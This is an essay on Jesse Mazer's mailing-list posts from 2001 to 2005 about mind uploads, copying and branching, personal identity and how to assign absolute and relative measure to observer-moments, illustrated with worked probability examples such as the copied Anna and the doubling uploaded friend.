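# Jesse Mazer on mind uploads, copies and personal identity

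## Background to 2003: copied minds and the probability of being someone

Jesse Mazer took part in two internet mailing lists, the Everything list and SL4, where people in the early 2000s discussed multiple universes, artificial minds and what would happen to someone whose brain was copied into a computer. In posts from January 2001 onwards, he repeatedly asked how probable it is to be one conscious being rather than another, and what that being should expect to experience next. In 2004 he proposed that the answers to these two questions determine each other.

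Wei Dai announced the Everything mailing list in 1998, inviting people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist (Dai 1998, *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*). His suggested topics included what prior probability to give the universe one is in, and how to predict the future if every future happens somewhere. His reading list had papers by the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

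SL4 was Eliezer Yudkowsky's list, an offshoot of an older futurist list called Extropians. The name stands for "Shock Level 4". *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, explains this as a label for the most shocking ideas about future technology, which most people cannot think about coherently. The list was running by 12 March 2000, the date of a post that Greg A (2000) answers. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list, moderated to keep people on advanced subjects. This account of Mazer's views relies on his Everything-list posts.

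### Uploads and survival

An upload is a mind run as a computer program built from a scan of a brain. Bostrom (2002), in *Observation Selection Theory*, describes the science-fiction procedure, which is to catalogue what each type of neuron does, take a particular brain apart to map its network, emulate that network on a powerful computer, and connect the emulation to some kind of body or senses. How detailed the map must be is an open question. Stathis Papaioannou, another list member, pointed out that long-term memory depends on proteins in the synapses as well as on the wiring. Mazer (2005), in *RE: where do copies come from?*, replied that a scan could presumably record the protein and neurotransmitter levels too.

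In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) sorts uploading procedures by what happens to the original. Destructive uploading slices up a frozen brain and loads the result into a computer. Gradual uploading replaces neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. Nondestructive uploading scans the brain and leaves it running, so the original and the upload both exist afterwards.

That last case is an example of copying, which means making a second running instance of a mind within one universe. Branching is the splitting of one world into several, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The two can look much the same to the person involved, who has one past and two futures, but only copies could meet each other.

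Philosophers disagree about whether an upload of you would be you. The psychological view holds that a person survives wherever the right continuity of memories and mental states survives, so a conscious upload would be you. The biological or bodily view holds that a person survives only if the same living brain or organism does, so destructive uploading kills you and leaves a close copy. Closest-continuer theorists say the upload is you if nothing closer to you still exists. Some philosophers think identity is a further fact beyond all physical and mental continuity, as a soul would be. Derek Parfit denied that there is such a fact. If he was right, then once you know how the upload is connected to the original, there is nothing left to discover about whether they are the same person.

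Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17% a biological one and 12% a further-fact one. Asked about teletransportation, which destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death.

Chalmers gives two opposing arguments about whether a person survives destructive uploading. In the first, a nondestructive scan of Dave produces DigiDave while the original body, BioDave, lives on. BioDave seems to be Dave, so DigiDave is not, and it is hard to see how destroying BioDave would make DigiDave Dave. In the second, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month, for 100 months, with circuits that function identically. No single month seems to be the one that kills Dave. Shortening the process to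 hours, then seconds, then an instant turns it into destructive uploading, which Dave apparently still survives.

The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers leans towards survival, though he says he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He thinks the optimist's best reply to the BioDave argument is to treat the case as fission. On this view, which follows Parfit, Dave survives as both BioDave and the upload, though he is strictly identical to neither, and survival is what he should care about. This leaves an awkward question about what Dave should expect to see when he wakes up after the scan, if he will survive as both.

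### Self-sampling and the reference class

Suppose a machine copies Anna while she sleeps. One of the two wakes in a red room and the other in a white room. Each remembers being Anna and knows the set-up, but still has her eyes shut. How confident should each be that her room is red?

The natural answer is one half, which follows from the self-sampling principle that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers you might be. Bostrom refined this by sampling observer-moments, which are brief time-segments of one observer. In his example, Mr. Amnesiac spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2, and can't remember how long he has been anywhere. At any given time he should put probability 2/3 on Room 1, because two thirds of his moments are there. Bostrom gets the same answer with two different people, one who spends two hours in Room 1 and another who spends one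 hour in Room 2. So if the red-room Anna sits in the dark for two hours and the white-room Anna for one, and neither can keep track of time, each should be 2/3 confident that she is in the red room.

Time-slices of equal length can get different weights. The weight given to an observer-moment or a universe when assigning probabilities is called its measure. Bostrom was inclined to count subjective time, in which case an upload on a faster computer would produce more observer-moments per second and get a larger share of the total probability.

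A random draw also requires a pool, which Bostrom calls the reference class, and he showed that the choice of pool changes the resulting probability. In one example, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one observer with a black beard and one with a white beard, and on tails it creates only the one with a black beard. Each observer spends an hour in the dark, then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. If you see that your beard is black, how likely is it that the coin landed heads?

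If each observer contributes one moment per hour to a single pool, tails gives two moments and heads gives four, and in each case one of them is a moment of seeing a black beard. Seeing a black beard therefore has probability 1/2 on tails and 1/4 on heads, so the probability of heads given that evidence is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. If the moments of seeing a black beard instead form their own class, the evidence is certain whichever way the coin fell, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

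The 1/3 answer uses the same reasoning as the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in the sequence of humans that there will probably not be vastly more of them. Bostrom preferred to let the reference class vary with what an observer-moment knows. He argued that this is not entirely arbitrary, since someone who has looked in the mirror has information about the coin that someone in the dark lacks, but he defended it only as one permissible choice.

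Some choices of reference class are safer than others. In *Re: The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2001) told the Everything list that the doomsday argument requires moments that feel different to share a class, whereas his own argument that we may be living in a computer simulation requires this only of moments that feel exactly the same. The two Annas' experiences feel exactly the same while their eyes are shut, so the answer of one half needs only the weaker assumption and is about as secure as this kind of reasoning gets.

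Dai (2002) retracted his earlier conclusion that self-sampling was wrong. In his test case, two copies of a subject each pick an option. One copy's pick determines which television the subject wins, and the other's determines whether the subject also gets a stereo or another television. Dai decided that his bad result came from leaving out game theory. The copies share the same preferences, but their choices interact, and a copy who considers only which one they probably are overlooks this interaction.

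### Absolute and relative self-sampling

Members of the Everything list also disagreed about which observer-moment to treat as randomly drawn. Under the Absolute Self-Sampling Assumption (ASSA), you reason as if your present observer-moment were drawn from all observer-moments, weighted by absolute measure, the probability of being a given observer-moment at all. Under the Relative Self-Sampling Assumption (RSSA), you reason as if your next observer-moment were drawn from those that continue your present one, weighted by relative measure, the probability that one observer-moment is followed by another.

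Anna's rooms separate the two. Say the red-room Anna gets two hours in the dark and the white-room Anna one, and every moment has equal absolute weight. By ASSA, a moment picked from those three hours is in the red room with probability 2/3. Now go back to Anna falling asleep. Two waking moments continue that one, and if they have equal relative weight, RSSA gives 1/2 for red. How long each woman stays in her room afterwards makes no difference. (The equal weights are assumptions for the sake of illustration.)

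The two probabilities are consistent because 2/3 is the answer to "where am I now?" and 1/2 is the answer to "where will I wake?" The argument was over which question is basic. Replying to Mazer (2001) in *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"*, Bruno Marchal summarized the argument in March 2001. He listed himself, Russell Standish and George Levy as favouring a relative measure. As Marchal recalled, Jacques Mallah objected that a separate relative measure is unnecessary because relative probabilities can be derived from an absolute measure by ordinary conditioning, just as the chance of rain given clouds can be derived from the chances of rain and of clouds.

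Mallah's point is arithmetically correct. But conditioning on "what comes next for Anna" requires already knowing which moments count as next for Anna, and a list of absolute weights does not contain that information. The obvious place to get it is a theory of personal identity.

### Killing 50 of 100 copies

An early dispute over how much copies matter took place in November 1998, after James Higgo asked whether many-worlds implies immortality, since you always survive in some branch. Mallah argued that it doesn't, because the total measure of all your copies shrinks by the same factor as your apparent chance of survival. He compared this to killing 50 of 100 copies of you, which would give you a 50% chance of being killed.

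Hal Finney (1998), in *Re: Quantum Theory of Immortality*, answered that if the 100 copies are identical, you are still alive. He thought there had only ever been one consciousness, running in parallel on 100 brains. To argue for this, he imagined a conscious AI program running in lockstep on 100 computers. If 50 of them are shut down, the AI feels no change. He then imagined wires connecting every point in each computer's circuits to the matching points in the other 99. In his view, this would really be one computer with a lot of redundancy, and removing half the redundancy would also make no difference to the AI.

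Finney next replaced the wires with variable resistors, which poses a problem for anyone who wants to treat the two set-ups differently. There are 100 separate machines when the resistance is high enough and one machine when it is low. At some resistance in between, a single mind would have to become 100, and he found it unreasonable to think there is an objective threshold. Another example challenges anyone who says that the AI loses something in both cases. An AI running on a single computer with double-width metal traces surely doesn't feel any different from one running on a computer with thin traces, yet Finney could split the wider computer down the middle with the same resistors.

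Yudkowsky had tried something similar on the Extropians list in September 1997. In *Re: Does a copy know?*, he imagined slowly exchanging the parts of two synchronised copies of a program and asked which one was you at the halfway point. He also asked whether a triply redundant processor would mean there were six of you.

Finney's argument is strong against counting minds by counting machines, but weaker against Mallah, who was talking about weight. A weight can change smoothly as the dial turns, even if a number of minds cannot. Mallah could also grant that the AI feels nothing, since his claim was about how probable it is to be that AI, and nobody feels their own measure. I think most readers will agree that the drawback is having to take seriously the idea that a thick computer might carry more weight than a thin one.

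It also matters that Finney wrote "identical" in capitals. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Finney and Dai (2007) considered a case with 91 different people on one side and one on the other, and Finney found it compelling to think that you are in the larger group. So Finney would count the two Annas as one consciousness only until they open their eyes.

### Mazer's posts of 2001

Mazer approached the same problem through the theory of consciousness, in a dispute with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec held that even a rock, under a suitable interpretation, implements any computation, including a mind, and that no interpretation is the true one. Mazer (2001), in *Re: 3 possible views of "consciousness"*, dated 29 January, objected that this leaves no reason to expect an orderly world. Many possible computations match your brain up to now and then have the universe become chaotic. Unless some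 experiences are objectively more probable than others, you should worry that this will happen.

Mazer's post of 30 January 2001 bears most directly on uploading. He thought there were strong arguments that the same computation gives the same experience, and cited the thought experiment of replacing each neuron with a chip that responds in the same way. But he was unhappy with "computation" as the criterion because of Moravec's rock. He preferred "causal structure", though he admitted that he had no precise definition of it. He wrote that the ticks of a clock would not share his brain's causal structure, but that a computer simulation of his brain should, even if the computer belonged to a vanished civilisation and nobody knew what its 1's and 0's stood for.

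This view is about whether an upload has the right experiences, and leaves open whether it is the same person. In these posts, Mazer came closest to addressing that question when he said that "I" am not identical to my brain. He suspected that many overlapping patterns of activity in one brain, such as the activity in each hemisphere, have their own experiences, and that "I" am just one of those patterns.

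In a post of 5 February 2001, Mazer stated that running a simulation several times adds to the global probability of the experience that goes with it, while replaying a recording does not. He argued that if common physical systems make their experiences more probable, this would explain why we don't find the laws of physics breaking down around us. His position is closer to Mallah's than to Finney's, although he mentioned neither.

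On 14 March Mazer wrote to the whole list about the problem of choosing a measure. The idea that everything exists is attractive because nobody then has to explain why these laws of physics hold rather than others. But some measure is needed to make the haywire worlds improbable, and one can then ask why it should be that measure rather than another. As Mazer read it, Tegmark's approach gave each distinct mathematical structure equal weight, so an observer is ten times more likely to be in a structure with 100 observers than in one with 10. Mazer saw no reason why this had to be so; one could just as well weight structures by simplicity.

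He could think of four responses. The first was to give up on a global measure, as he took Higgo to do, and with it all talk of the probability of future events. The second was to accept the rule of one structure, one vote. The third was to start from the weights in many-worlds quantum mechanics and hope they turn out elegant enough to justify. He favoured the fourth, which was to show that only one measure is consistent with some more basic assumptions.

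Michiel de Jong suggested a fifth, Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours whatever short computer programs can produce. He said it approximates any candidate measure to within a constant. Mazer replied that it could not approximate *all* of them, since he could pick a measure with 100% of its weight on one string of bits. De Jong agreed that this was a big problem and eventually said there is no global measure. Standish proposed letting the observer determine the measure, by grouping together descriptions that mean the same thing to that observer. Mazer had already noted that observer-relative measures would still need a rule for which observers use which measure. The argument continues, and *PSA: There's a third option in the "measure problem"* describes two decades of debate between people who want an objective prior and people who think our preferences set the weights.

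Mazer's hope for a unique measure rested on an idea he had sketched in January. In a universe with 999 minds of insect-level complexity and one human-level mind, a simple head count makes the probability of being the human-level mind 1/1000, but he thought a proper theory of consciousness might make it much greater. If every possible mental pattern exists, there might then be only one self-consistent way to assign probabilities to them, just as a large set of simultaneous equations may have a single solution. He did not yet say what the equations were.

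## 2004: Mazer's proposal that two probabilities fix each other

In January 2004 Mazer told the Everything list that he was attracted to circular definitions of measure, because he hoped only one measure would satisfy the right set of constraints. Marchal then found an older post of Mazer's and asked how its idea could partly save the ASSA. Mazer replied on 1 February by summarizing what he called his "pet theory". He warned that it was vague, and that developing it would take better ideas about consciousness than he had.

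### The functions F and G

The theory gives observer-moments an absolute measure, which Mazer called "probability-of-being", and a relative measure, which he called "probability-of-becoming". He admitted that the first can seem meaningless, since you are certain to be having the experience you are having. He treated it as a rule for reasoning, which you can follow without believing that God used a random-number generator to put souls into bodies.

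The relative measure depends partly on similarity. Your next experience is unlikely to be that of George W. Bush in the White House, because Bush's memories and personality are so different from yours. It also depends on the absolute measure of the moment you might move to. A moment of talking to an intelligent white rabbit could be close to your present one in memory and personality, but such moments are improbable in themselves, so you are unlikely to find yourself in one. On 4 February Mazer put this as a function, F:

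P(A→B) = F(properties of A, properties of B, P(B))

Here P(A→B) is the relative measure from A to B, and P(B) is the absolute measure of B. A second function, G, goes the other way:

P(B) = G(all the relative measures between B and other moments)

A moment gets a high absolute measure if it is a likely next or past experience for many moments with high absolute measure. Mazer didn't know how to quantify similarity or combine it with absolute measure. He expected a theory of consciousness to supply F and G, after which one could solve for all the probabilities together.

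Mazer modeled his proposal on Google's ranking of web pages. A page ranks highly if many pages link to it, and a link from a high-ranking page counts for more. Each rank depends on other ranks, but a computer can still find a set of ranks that are consistent with each other. A page's popularity corresponds to absolute measure, and a link corresponds to a high relative measure. He noted that the links would need weights, and that the weight of a link from A to B would have to depend partly on B's popularity.

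As in 2001, he hoped that the equations would have only one solution, so that the choice of measure would not be arbitrary.

### The compatibility condition

Also on 4 February, Mazer proposed a test for whether an absolute and a relative measure belong together. Draw a moment A at random by absolute measure, then draw a next moment B by relative measure from A. The overall chance of ending up with B should equal B's absolute measure:

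P(B) = Σ P(A)·P(A→B)

The sum runs over every moment A, including B itself. In the message that Saibal Mitra answered, Mazer reasoned that your current moment is also the next moment relative to the previous one. He argued that both descriptions are equally valid, so they should give the same probabilities. He compared this to a physical system at equilibrium, where the chance of finding it in a given state stays constant.

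Mazer later used a more familiar analogy of water tanks that pump into one another. The amount of water in a tank represents the absolute measure of a moment, and the rates at which water is pumped out represent the relative measures. Every tank must take in water as fast as it loses it.

Anna's rooms pass this test. If each hour in the dark counts as one moment, the red room has two moments and the white room has one. If sleeping Anna leads to the first red hour and the white hour with relative measure 1/2 each, and the first red hour leads to the second, then all three waking moments have the same absolute measure, half that of the sleeping moment. The red room has 2/3 of the waking measure, but Anna's chance of waking in it is still 1/2. (This example is not Mazer's.) In 2005 Mazer defended the combination similarly, applying the ASSA to the current moment and the RSSA to the next. He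 said that one of his moments and one of Russell Standish's might have about equal absolute measure, but that, given his current moment, another of his own would have a much higher relative measure than one of Standish's.

Mitra thought that the absolute measure was enough by itself. In his version a state S includes all the observer's memories, and the chance of moving from S to a later state S' that remembers it is just P(S')/P(S). Mazer replied with a multiverse of three moments. Even if you know all three absolute measures, the condition supplies three equations for six unknown relative measures, so something else has to settle them, and he wanted similarity to do it. Mitra conceded the point about the equations and added that the reverse does hold, since the relative measures determine the absolute ones. (More exactly, they do so in a finite system where every moment can eventually lead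 to every other.)

Mitra's other objection is harder to answer. Mazer wanted similarity in the theory so that experience would not jump between radically different people. Mitra asked how anyone could tell if it did. Mitra argued that we have only our present memories, so a theory only needs to make moments with inconsistent memories improbable. This seems right about evidence from the past, but it gives Mazer no reason to drop the question of what to expect next, which someone about to be copied will ask.

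### L, R and the nine later copies

Mazer let later moments affect earlier ones because of a thought experiment. A machine makes two copies of a person, L and R. Someone later copies R many more times, so that R becomes nine people while L remains one. (The labels and the number nine are illustrative.) The question is how strongly the original should expect to become R.

Dividing the probability equally at the first copying gives 1/2, while counting the people at the end gives 9/10, since nine of the ten come from R. List members had already discussed a similar puzzle, in which a coin toss decides whether someone will duplicate you. In 2001 Mazer asked whether your chance of seeing heads, which leads to duplication, is 1/2 or 2/3. George Levy answered that it is 1/2 from the outside and 2/3 from the inside.

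In the 2004 case, Mazer gave R a higher absolute measure than L because more future moments reinforce it. If R and L are equally similar to the original, F then implies that the original should expect to become R rather than L. Mazer gave no figure, and none can be calculated without F and G.

The compatibility condition alone does not produce this result. The table gives two illustrative sets of absolute measures for the case. The ten final people lead back to the original so that the weight can circulate. This loop is an artificial stand-in for the rest of the multiverse.

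| Moment | Original leads to R with 1/2 | Original leads to R with 9/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| L | 1/6 | 1/30 |
| R | 1/6 | 3/10 |
| L's successor | 1/6 | 1/30 |
| Each of R's nine successors | 1/54 | 1/30 |

Both columns satisfy the condition, and so would any other split. In the first, R's nine successors together weigh 1/6, the same as L's single successor, so nine weak links back to R count for no more than one strong link back to L. The extra weight Mazer wanted has to come from later moments for which R is the likely past, and they can supply it only if G gives them some weight that they do not inherit from R. If G had to weight the ten final people equally, the condition would force the 9/10 split, because each of R's successors gets a ninth of R's weight while L's successor gets all of L's.

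With reinforcement from the future, if the operator decides whether to copy R again only after the first copying, the original's chance of becoming R depends on a decision that nobody has made yet. This is odd, but Mazer could accept it, since he thought there is no time for the multiverse as a whole. Anyone who can't accept it has a reason to prefer equal division.

The condition is also hard to reconcile with Finney's 2005 claim that copying a mind doubles its measure. If the original is the only moment that leads to L and R, their weights must add up to the original's.

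### Do the equations have one solution?

A small example, again not Mazer's, shows how the hope of a single solution can fail. Take two moments, A and B. Each has similarity 1 to itself and similarity s to the other, where s is between 0 and 1. Let the relative measure be proportional to similarity times the absolute measure of the destination, which is about the simplest F that fits Mazer's description, and let the compatibility condition do the work of G. Writing p for P(A) and q for P(B), the condition for A is:

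p = p · p/(p + sq) + q · sp/(sp + q)

If neither moment has zero weight, this simplifies to p + sq = sp + q, so p and q are both 1/2. But p = 1, q = 0 is also a solution. A moment with zero weight receives none from the other moment, so A leads only to A and B stays at zero. By the same reasoning, p = 0, q = 1 is a solution. Choosing among these three solutions requires a further condition.

The even split is also unstable. If s is 1/2 and A starts with 0.6 of the weight, recalculating with the right-hand side raises A's share to about 0.62, and with further rounds it approaches 1.

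Ordinary page ranking avoids this because its links are fixed. The ranks describe an imaginary surfer who follows a link, say, 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. Each round of calculation shrinks the difference between any two candidate rankings to at most 85% of what it was. If two different rankings both stayed the same from round to round, the difference between them wouldn't shrink, so there can be only one such ranking. In Mazer's version, links strengthen as their target becomes more popular, so this argument no longer proves that there is only one solution.

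Adding random jumps to the two-moment example would not necessarily leave a single solution. With s at 1/2 and a 15% chance of a jump that is equally likely to land on either moment, there are still three solutions: the even split, a split of roughly 0.74 to 0.26, and its mirror image. A 20% chance leaves only the even split. But the jumps need a rule for where they land, and making every moment equally likely is itself a choice of measure, which Mazer wanted the equations to provide.

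In June 2005 Mazer proposed a specific F in answer to a question from Finney. The relative measure from y to x would be S(y→x)·p(x), where S is an intrinsic similarity and p(x) is the absolute measure of x. He wrote out the equations for three moments and divided each by the absolute measure of one moment. This left linear equations in which the similarities multiplied by the absolute measures must add up to 1 for every moment. He thought this might give a unique answer. Dividing by an absolute measure assumes it is not zero, which rules out the two lopsided solutions from the example above.

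It doesn't guarantee that the remaining solution is a set of probabilities. Suppose a middle moment has similarity 0.8 to each of two outer moments, which have similarity 0.4 to each other, and each moment has similarity 1 to itself. The only solution whose weights add up to 1 gives each outer moment a weight of 1 and the middle one a weight of −1.

This formula can also work against Mazer's own view of the copying case. Leave out the original, let L and its successor have similarity 1/2 to each other, let R and its nine successors all have similarity 1/2 to one another, and set every similarity between the two groups to zero. R then gets 3 units of weight for every 11 that L gets. The similarity-weighted total around each moment has to be the same, so a moment with many close relatives ends up with less. On the web, extra links raise a page's rank. (Both calculations are illustrations, and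 other choices of similarity would give other numbers.)

### What the theory implies for an upload

Mazer did not mention uploads in his posts of February 2004, so their place in the theory is an inference. F compares moments by their formal properties, and the properties he named were memories and personality, not neurons. If an upload's first waking moment closely resembles the last moment before the scan, it is a candidate for what the person experiences next, whatever happened to the brain. On 16 January, Mazer (2004) had suggested that a theory might treat each distinct computation as a distinct observer-moment. Under such a theory, an upload that ran exactly the same computation as the brain would have the same moments as the brain, not just similar ones.

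This suggests how to answer the question of what Dave should expect after a nondestructive scan. If BioDave and DigiDave resemble him equally, his chance of waking as each is proportional to its absolute measure. He doesn't need to know which of them is strictly identical to him. If someone plans to make many more copies of DigiDave, Mazer's view of the L and R case implies that Dave should lean towards expecting to wake as DigiDave.

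F also does not depend on causal connection. Finney asked in 2005 how to link predecessors and successors when copies might exist in the past, the future or a distant universe, and Mazer answered in terms of similarity and absolute probability alone. So a program that happened to have Dave's memories, in a galaxy where nobody had ever scanned Dave, would be a possible next step for him too. People who hold the biological view of survival will reject this from the start. Mazer's theory assumes something like the psychological view and gives them no new reason to accept it.

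### One pool, and no separate count of universes

Mazer thought that his theory would also solve Bostrom's problem of the reference class, because the class would include all observer-moments, weighted by absolute measure. Probabilities would then depend on how the weights are assigned. In Bostrom's case of the black and white beards, suppose that both results of the coin toss happen somewhere. If every moment has equal weight, someone who sees a black beard should give heads a probability of 1/2. If each result gets half the total weight, the probability should be 1/3. G is needed to choose between these weightings.

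In the January post, Mazer had objected to a procedure that he said a number of people on the list would use, citing a post of Finney's as an example. The procedure first puts a measure on all universes, whether or not they could support observers, and then uses the anthropic principle to adjust for how many observers each one contains. Mazer had no objection to using it as a rule of thumb, but he thought that as the final theory of everything it would involve dualism about mind and matter, presumably because it describes the physical worlds completely and then adds the minds by a separate rule. He found dualism inelegant and wanted a single measure on observer-moments that already took the anthropic principle into account.

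Mazer's proposal also requires the laws of physics to follow from the same equations. He said in 2005 that he hoped, like Marchal, to recover the appearance of a physical universe from the probabilities of different observations. Someone who starts with universes can take the laws of physics as given, but Mazer would have to derive them from a theory of consciousness that nobody had.

### Levy's objections

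Levy compared an absolute distribution over observer-moments to an absolute frame of reference in space. Physicists can measure how fast two objects move relative to each other without assuming that anything is at absolute rest, and Levy thought that relative measures could likewise do without an absolute one. He said the ASSA also needed the extra assumption that an objective reality exists.

Mazer replied that he assumed only that a theory could derive each measure from the other, not that he knew the absolute distribution. He hoped that this would fix both measures. He also argued that believing in objectively correct relative measures already assumes an objective truth, and that the subjective position was Wei Dai's, which lets observers assume any probabilities they like. Levy had called the two approaches incompatible, so Mazer asked him for a case where their predictions would differ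 even though the measures satisfied the compatibility condition.

This is a good reply to the charge of assuming too much knowledge, and it raises some difficulty for anyone who wants objective relative measures and nothing else. But it depends on the equations having only one solution. If they have three, as in the two-moment example, the mutual constraints don't determine which absolute distribution is the real one, and Levy's comparison is again largely convincing.

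Later the same day Levy argued that the absolute probability of any moment is infinitesimal, because the number of possible moments is enormous, perhaps infinite, and states without consciousness greatly outnumber them. In his view, absolute probability is meaningful only if it is normalised, which turns it into a conditional probability. He thought the relative measures were infinitesimal too, since a physical state has many more ways to decay into something unconscious than to become another conscious moment.

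Tiny values alone are not a serious problem. A dart has no real chance of hitting any exact point on a board, but it is twice as likely to land in one region as in another half the size. Normalising does not give Levy the kind of conditional probability he needs. "Given that I am one of the two Annas, which one am I?" is a conditional question about the present, and its answer can differ from the chance of becoming one of them next. Mazer included only observer-moments in his equations, and told Mitra he was assuming that every moment has some next experience. Levy's point about decay into unconsciousness counts against Mazer only if that assumption is wrong.

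The infinity is more troublesome because it can leave Mazer's equations with no solution. If each moment in an endless row leads to its left and right neighbours with relative measure 1/2, the compatibility condition requires every moment to have the same weight, but infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1.

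## 2005: copying, branching and the survival of uploaded minds

In April 2005 Mazer and Finney debated whether copying a mind raises its measure. Finney thought copying doubles it, while branching leaves the total unchanged.

### Finney's rule for copies and branches

Finney used Schmidhuber's definition of measure, which weights each universe by the length of the computer program that generates it. Every extra bit of program halves the weight. A universe that needs a 10-bit program therefore has a measure of 1/2^10, or 1/1024. (The program lengths here are illustrations, and a real universe would need a much longer program.)

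Suppose Anna lives in that universe and tosses a quantum coin, which splits the world in two. A program that generates only the heads branch needs one more bit to specify the result. Its 11 bits give the heads branch a measure of 1/2048. The tails branch gets the same, so the two Annas together have 1/1024, which is what Anna had before the toss.

Suppose instead that a machine copies Anna and nobody tosses a coin. If the universe is deterministic, the original 10-bit program generates the machine and both Annas without an extra bit, so the universe keeps its measure of 1/1024. Finney counted the full 1/1024 for each copy, giving the two Annas a total of 2/1024.

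In November 2002 Finney had already distinguished quantum branching from copying a conscious program. He agreed that if you toss ten quantum coins and live only if all land heads, you survive in one branch out of 1,024, so your chance of survival is about 0.001. In the copying case, someone suspends the program, makes 999 copies and starts them all up. By his 2005 rule, deleting 999 of the 1,000 programs would leave as much measure as before the copying, while the coins would leave only 1/1024 of it. But each of the 1,000 could also compare the measure after the deletion with the measure just before it, and by that comparison 99.9% disappears.

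The rule also brought Finney close to the view he had opposed in 1998, when he argued that shutting down 50 of 100 identical computers makes no difference to the mind running on them. He now thought that even exact copies add measure.

### "Doubles its measure relative to who?"

Mazer asked Finney, "Doubles its measure relative to who?" If someone copies you but not your friend, perhaps your measure doubles relative to your friend's. But if someone copies the whole planet, the relative measure of any two people on it stays the same.

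Finney replied that copying a planet would remove most of the practical problems, such as how much money each copy ends up with, and that the example was extremely impractical. He thought that copying a galaxy was physically infeasible. Copying one person might be possible someday, especially a person who runs as a computer program, and such people would have to deal with possible duplication every day. In June Finney compared copying to biological reproduction. He expected that people would come to want copies of themselves for the same reason that genes spread, which is that successful reproducers take up more of the universe's resources. (Whether a larger measure is worth having is a separate question.)

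How practical the example is doesn't matter to Mazer's question, which was about what "doubles" means. Finney gave a better answer when he agreed with a suggestion that Mazer had made himself, that moments after the copying have more measure than moments before it. This gives the copied planet some consequences. Say its population is constant, and it exists for 100 years before the copying and 100 years after. If copying doubles measure, someone who has lost track of the date should be 2/3 confident that the copying has already happened. If it doesn't, they should be 1/2 confident. (The example is an illustration.)

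Mazer also objected to deriving measure from the number of physical copies at all, because he leaned towards taking observer-moments as basic. He admitted that he would need a more developed theory to say whether copying and branching differ. His objection was a change of emphasis from 2001, when he said that running a simulation several times makes its experience more probable. His 2004 compatibility condition is hard to reconcile with doubling.

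Finney saw no conflict between starting from observer-moments and using Schmidhuber's approach, because that approach also defines a measure over observer-moments. This is a fair point, but that measure comes from programs that generate universes, and Mazer did not want to start from universes.

### Does it cost a bit to say which copy you are?

Finney counted one bit for the result of the coin toss in each branch, which raises the question of why each copy shouldn't need a bit too, especially given his later account. In July, Finney (2005) proposed in *UD + ASSA* that the measure of any pattern of information, including an observer, is the fraction of all possible programs that output it. He strongly suspected that most of the measure of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, where the first generates a universe and the second picks the observer out of it.

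Whether copying doubles Anna's measure depends on how the second part of the program locates her. If it uses an address and the universe has 1,024 places, any address takes 10 bits, whether or not anyone is there. With 10 bits for the universe and 10 for the address, Anna has a measure of 1/2^20. After the copying, there is an Anna at two addresses, so two 20-bit programs each output an Anna, and her total measure doubles.

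Suppose instead that the second part searches for someone who fits a description of Anna, and that the description also takes 10 bits. Before the copying, this gives her the same measure of 1/2^20. Afterwards two people fit, and the program needs another bit to say which one it wants. Each copy gets 1/2^21, and the total stays the same. (Both calculations are illustrations, not Finney's.)

Nelson (2007), in *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, assumed that finding an observer requires a search. He argued that someone among the enormous population of a galactic empire has less measure than you do, because a program needs a longer search algorithm to find them. He also repeated Yudkowsky's example of spending resources to build a unique arrow that points at you, which would make you easier to find and so increase your measure. Nelson found it bizarre that a theory would imply you should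 do this. Dai replied that the resources might be better used elsewhere and that it isn't clear how much measure an arrow would add.

Hutter (2009) gave a good reason to include the information needed to locate the observer. He argued in *A Complete Theory of Everything* that theories with ever larger universes eventually predict nothing unless they specify where the observer is. But his argument doesn't settle whether to locate the observer by address or by description, and Finney's doubling needs something like addresses.

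The amount of information needed to specify a branch is uncertain for a similar reason. A single short program might generate every branch, in which case the result of the coin toss would move into the second part, alongside the information about which copy to pick. Copying would then differ from branching only if specifying a copy takes less information than specifying a branch.

### An uploaded friend who doubles forever

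Mazer and Papaioannou also debated that month whether copying could let someone live forever. An ordinary person who faces the same risk of death every year will almost certainly die eventually. Mazer argued that a person with a growing number of copies might not, because it becomes less and less likely that all the copies will die at once.

On 21 April Papaioannou tried to put Mazer's argument into mathematical form. In the model, a friend of Mazer's lives on a computer network with infinite resources, and the number of copies of the friend doubles every period, reaching 2^n in period n. Each copy has a probability p of being deleted during a period, by suicide, murder or hardware failure. If at least one copy survives, the network restores the others from memory. If none survives, the friend suffers what Papaioannou called "Real Death".

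If the copies face independent risks, the probability of losing all of them in period n is p^(2^n), so the probability of surviving forever is:

(1 − p)(1 − p²)(1 − p⁴)(1 − p⁸)...

Papaioannou believed that this product lies between 0 and 1 but did not work it out. If p is 1/2, the product is 1/2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 255/256 and so on, which is about 0.35. Nearly all the danger comes in the first three periods, and a friend who survives them has a 99.6% chance of surviving forever. If p is 0.9, the overall chance is only about 0.003.

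Papaioannou then let p vary at random from one period to the next. It could stay very close to 1 for a long time, which would bring the product close to zero. Lower values of p later could not raise the product again, because none of the factors can be greater than 1. He concluded that Real Death becomes certain.

Mazer replied that as a population grows, p has to be closer to 1 to threaten it, which becomes less and less likely. He said someone would have to do the calculation, and that the answer might depend on the probability distribution of p.

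Neither of them did the calculation, but one case is easy. Suppose that every copy in a given period has the same p, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of p^(2^n) is then 1/(2^n + 1). If the periods are independent, the probability of surviving forever is 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 8/9 and so on, which is about 0.21. The friend is worse off with this random variation than with a constant p of 1/2, but death isn't certain. In period 10, when there are 1,024 copies, p must be above 0.9993 to give even a 50% chance of losing them all, and there is less than a one in a thousand chance of that.

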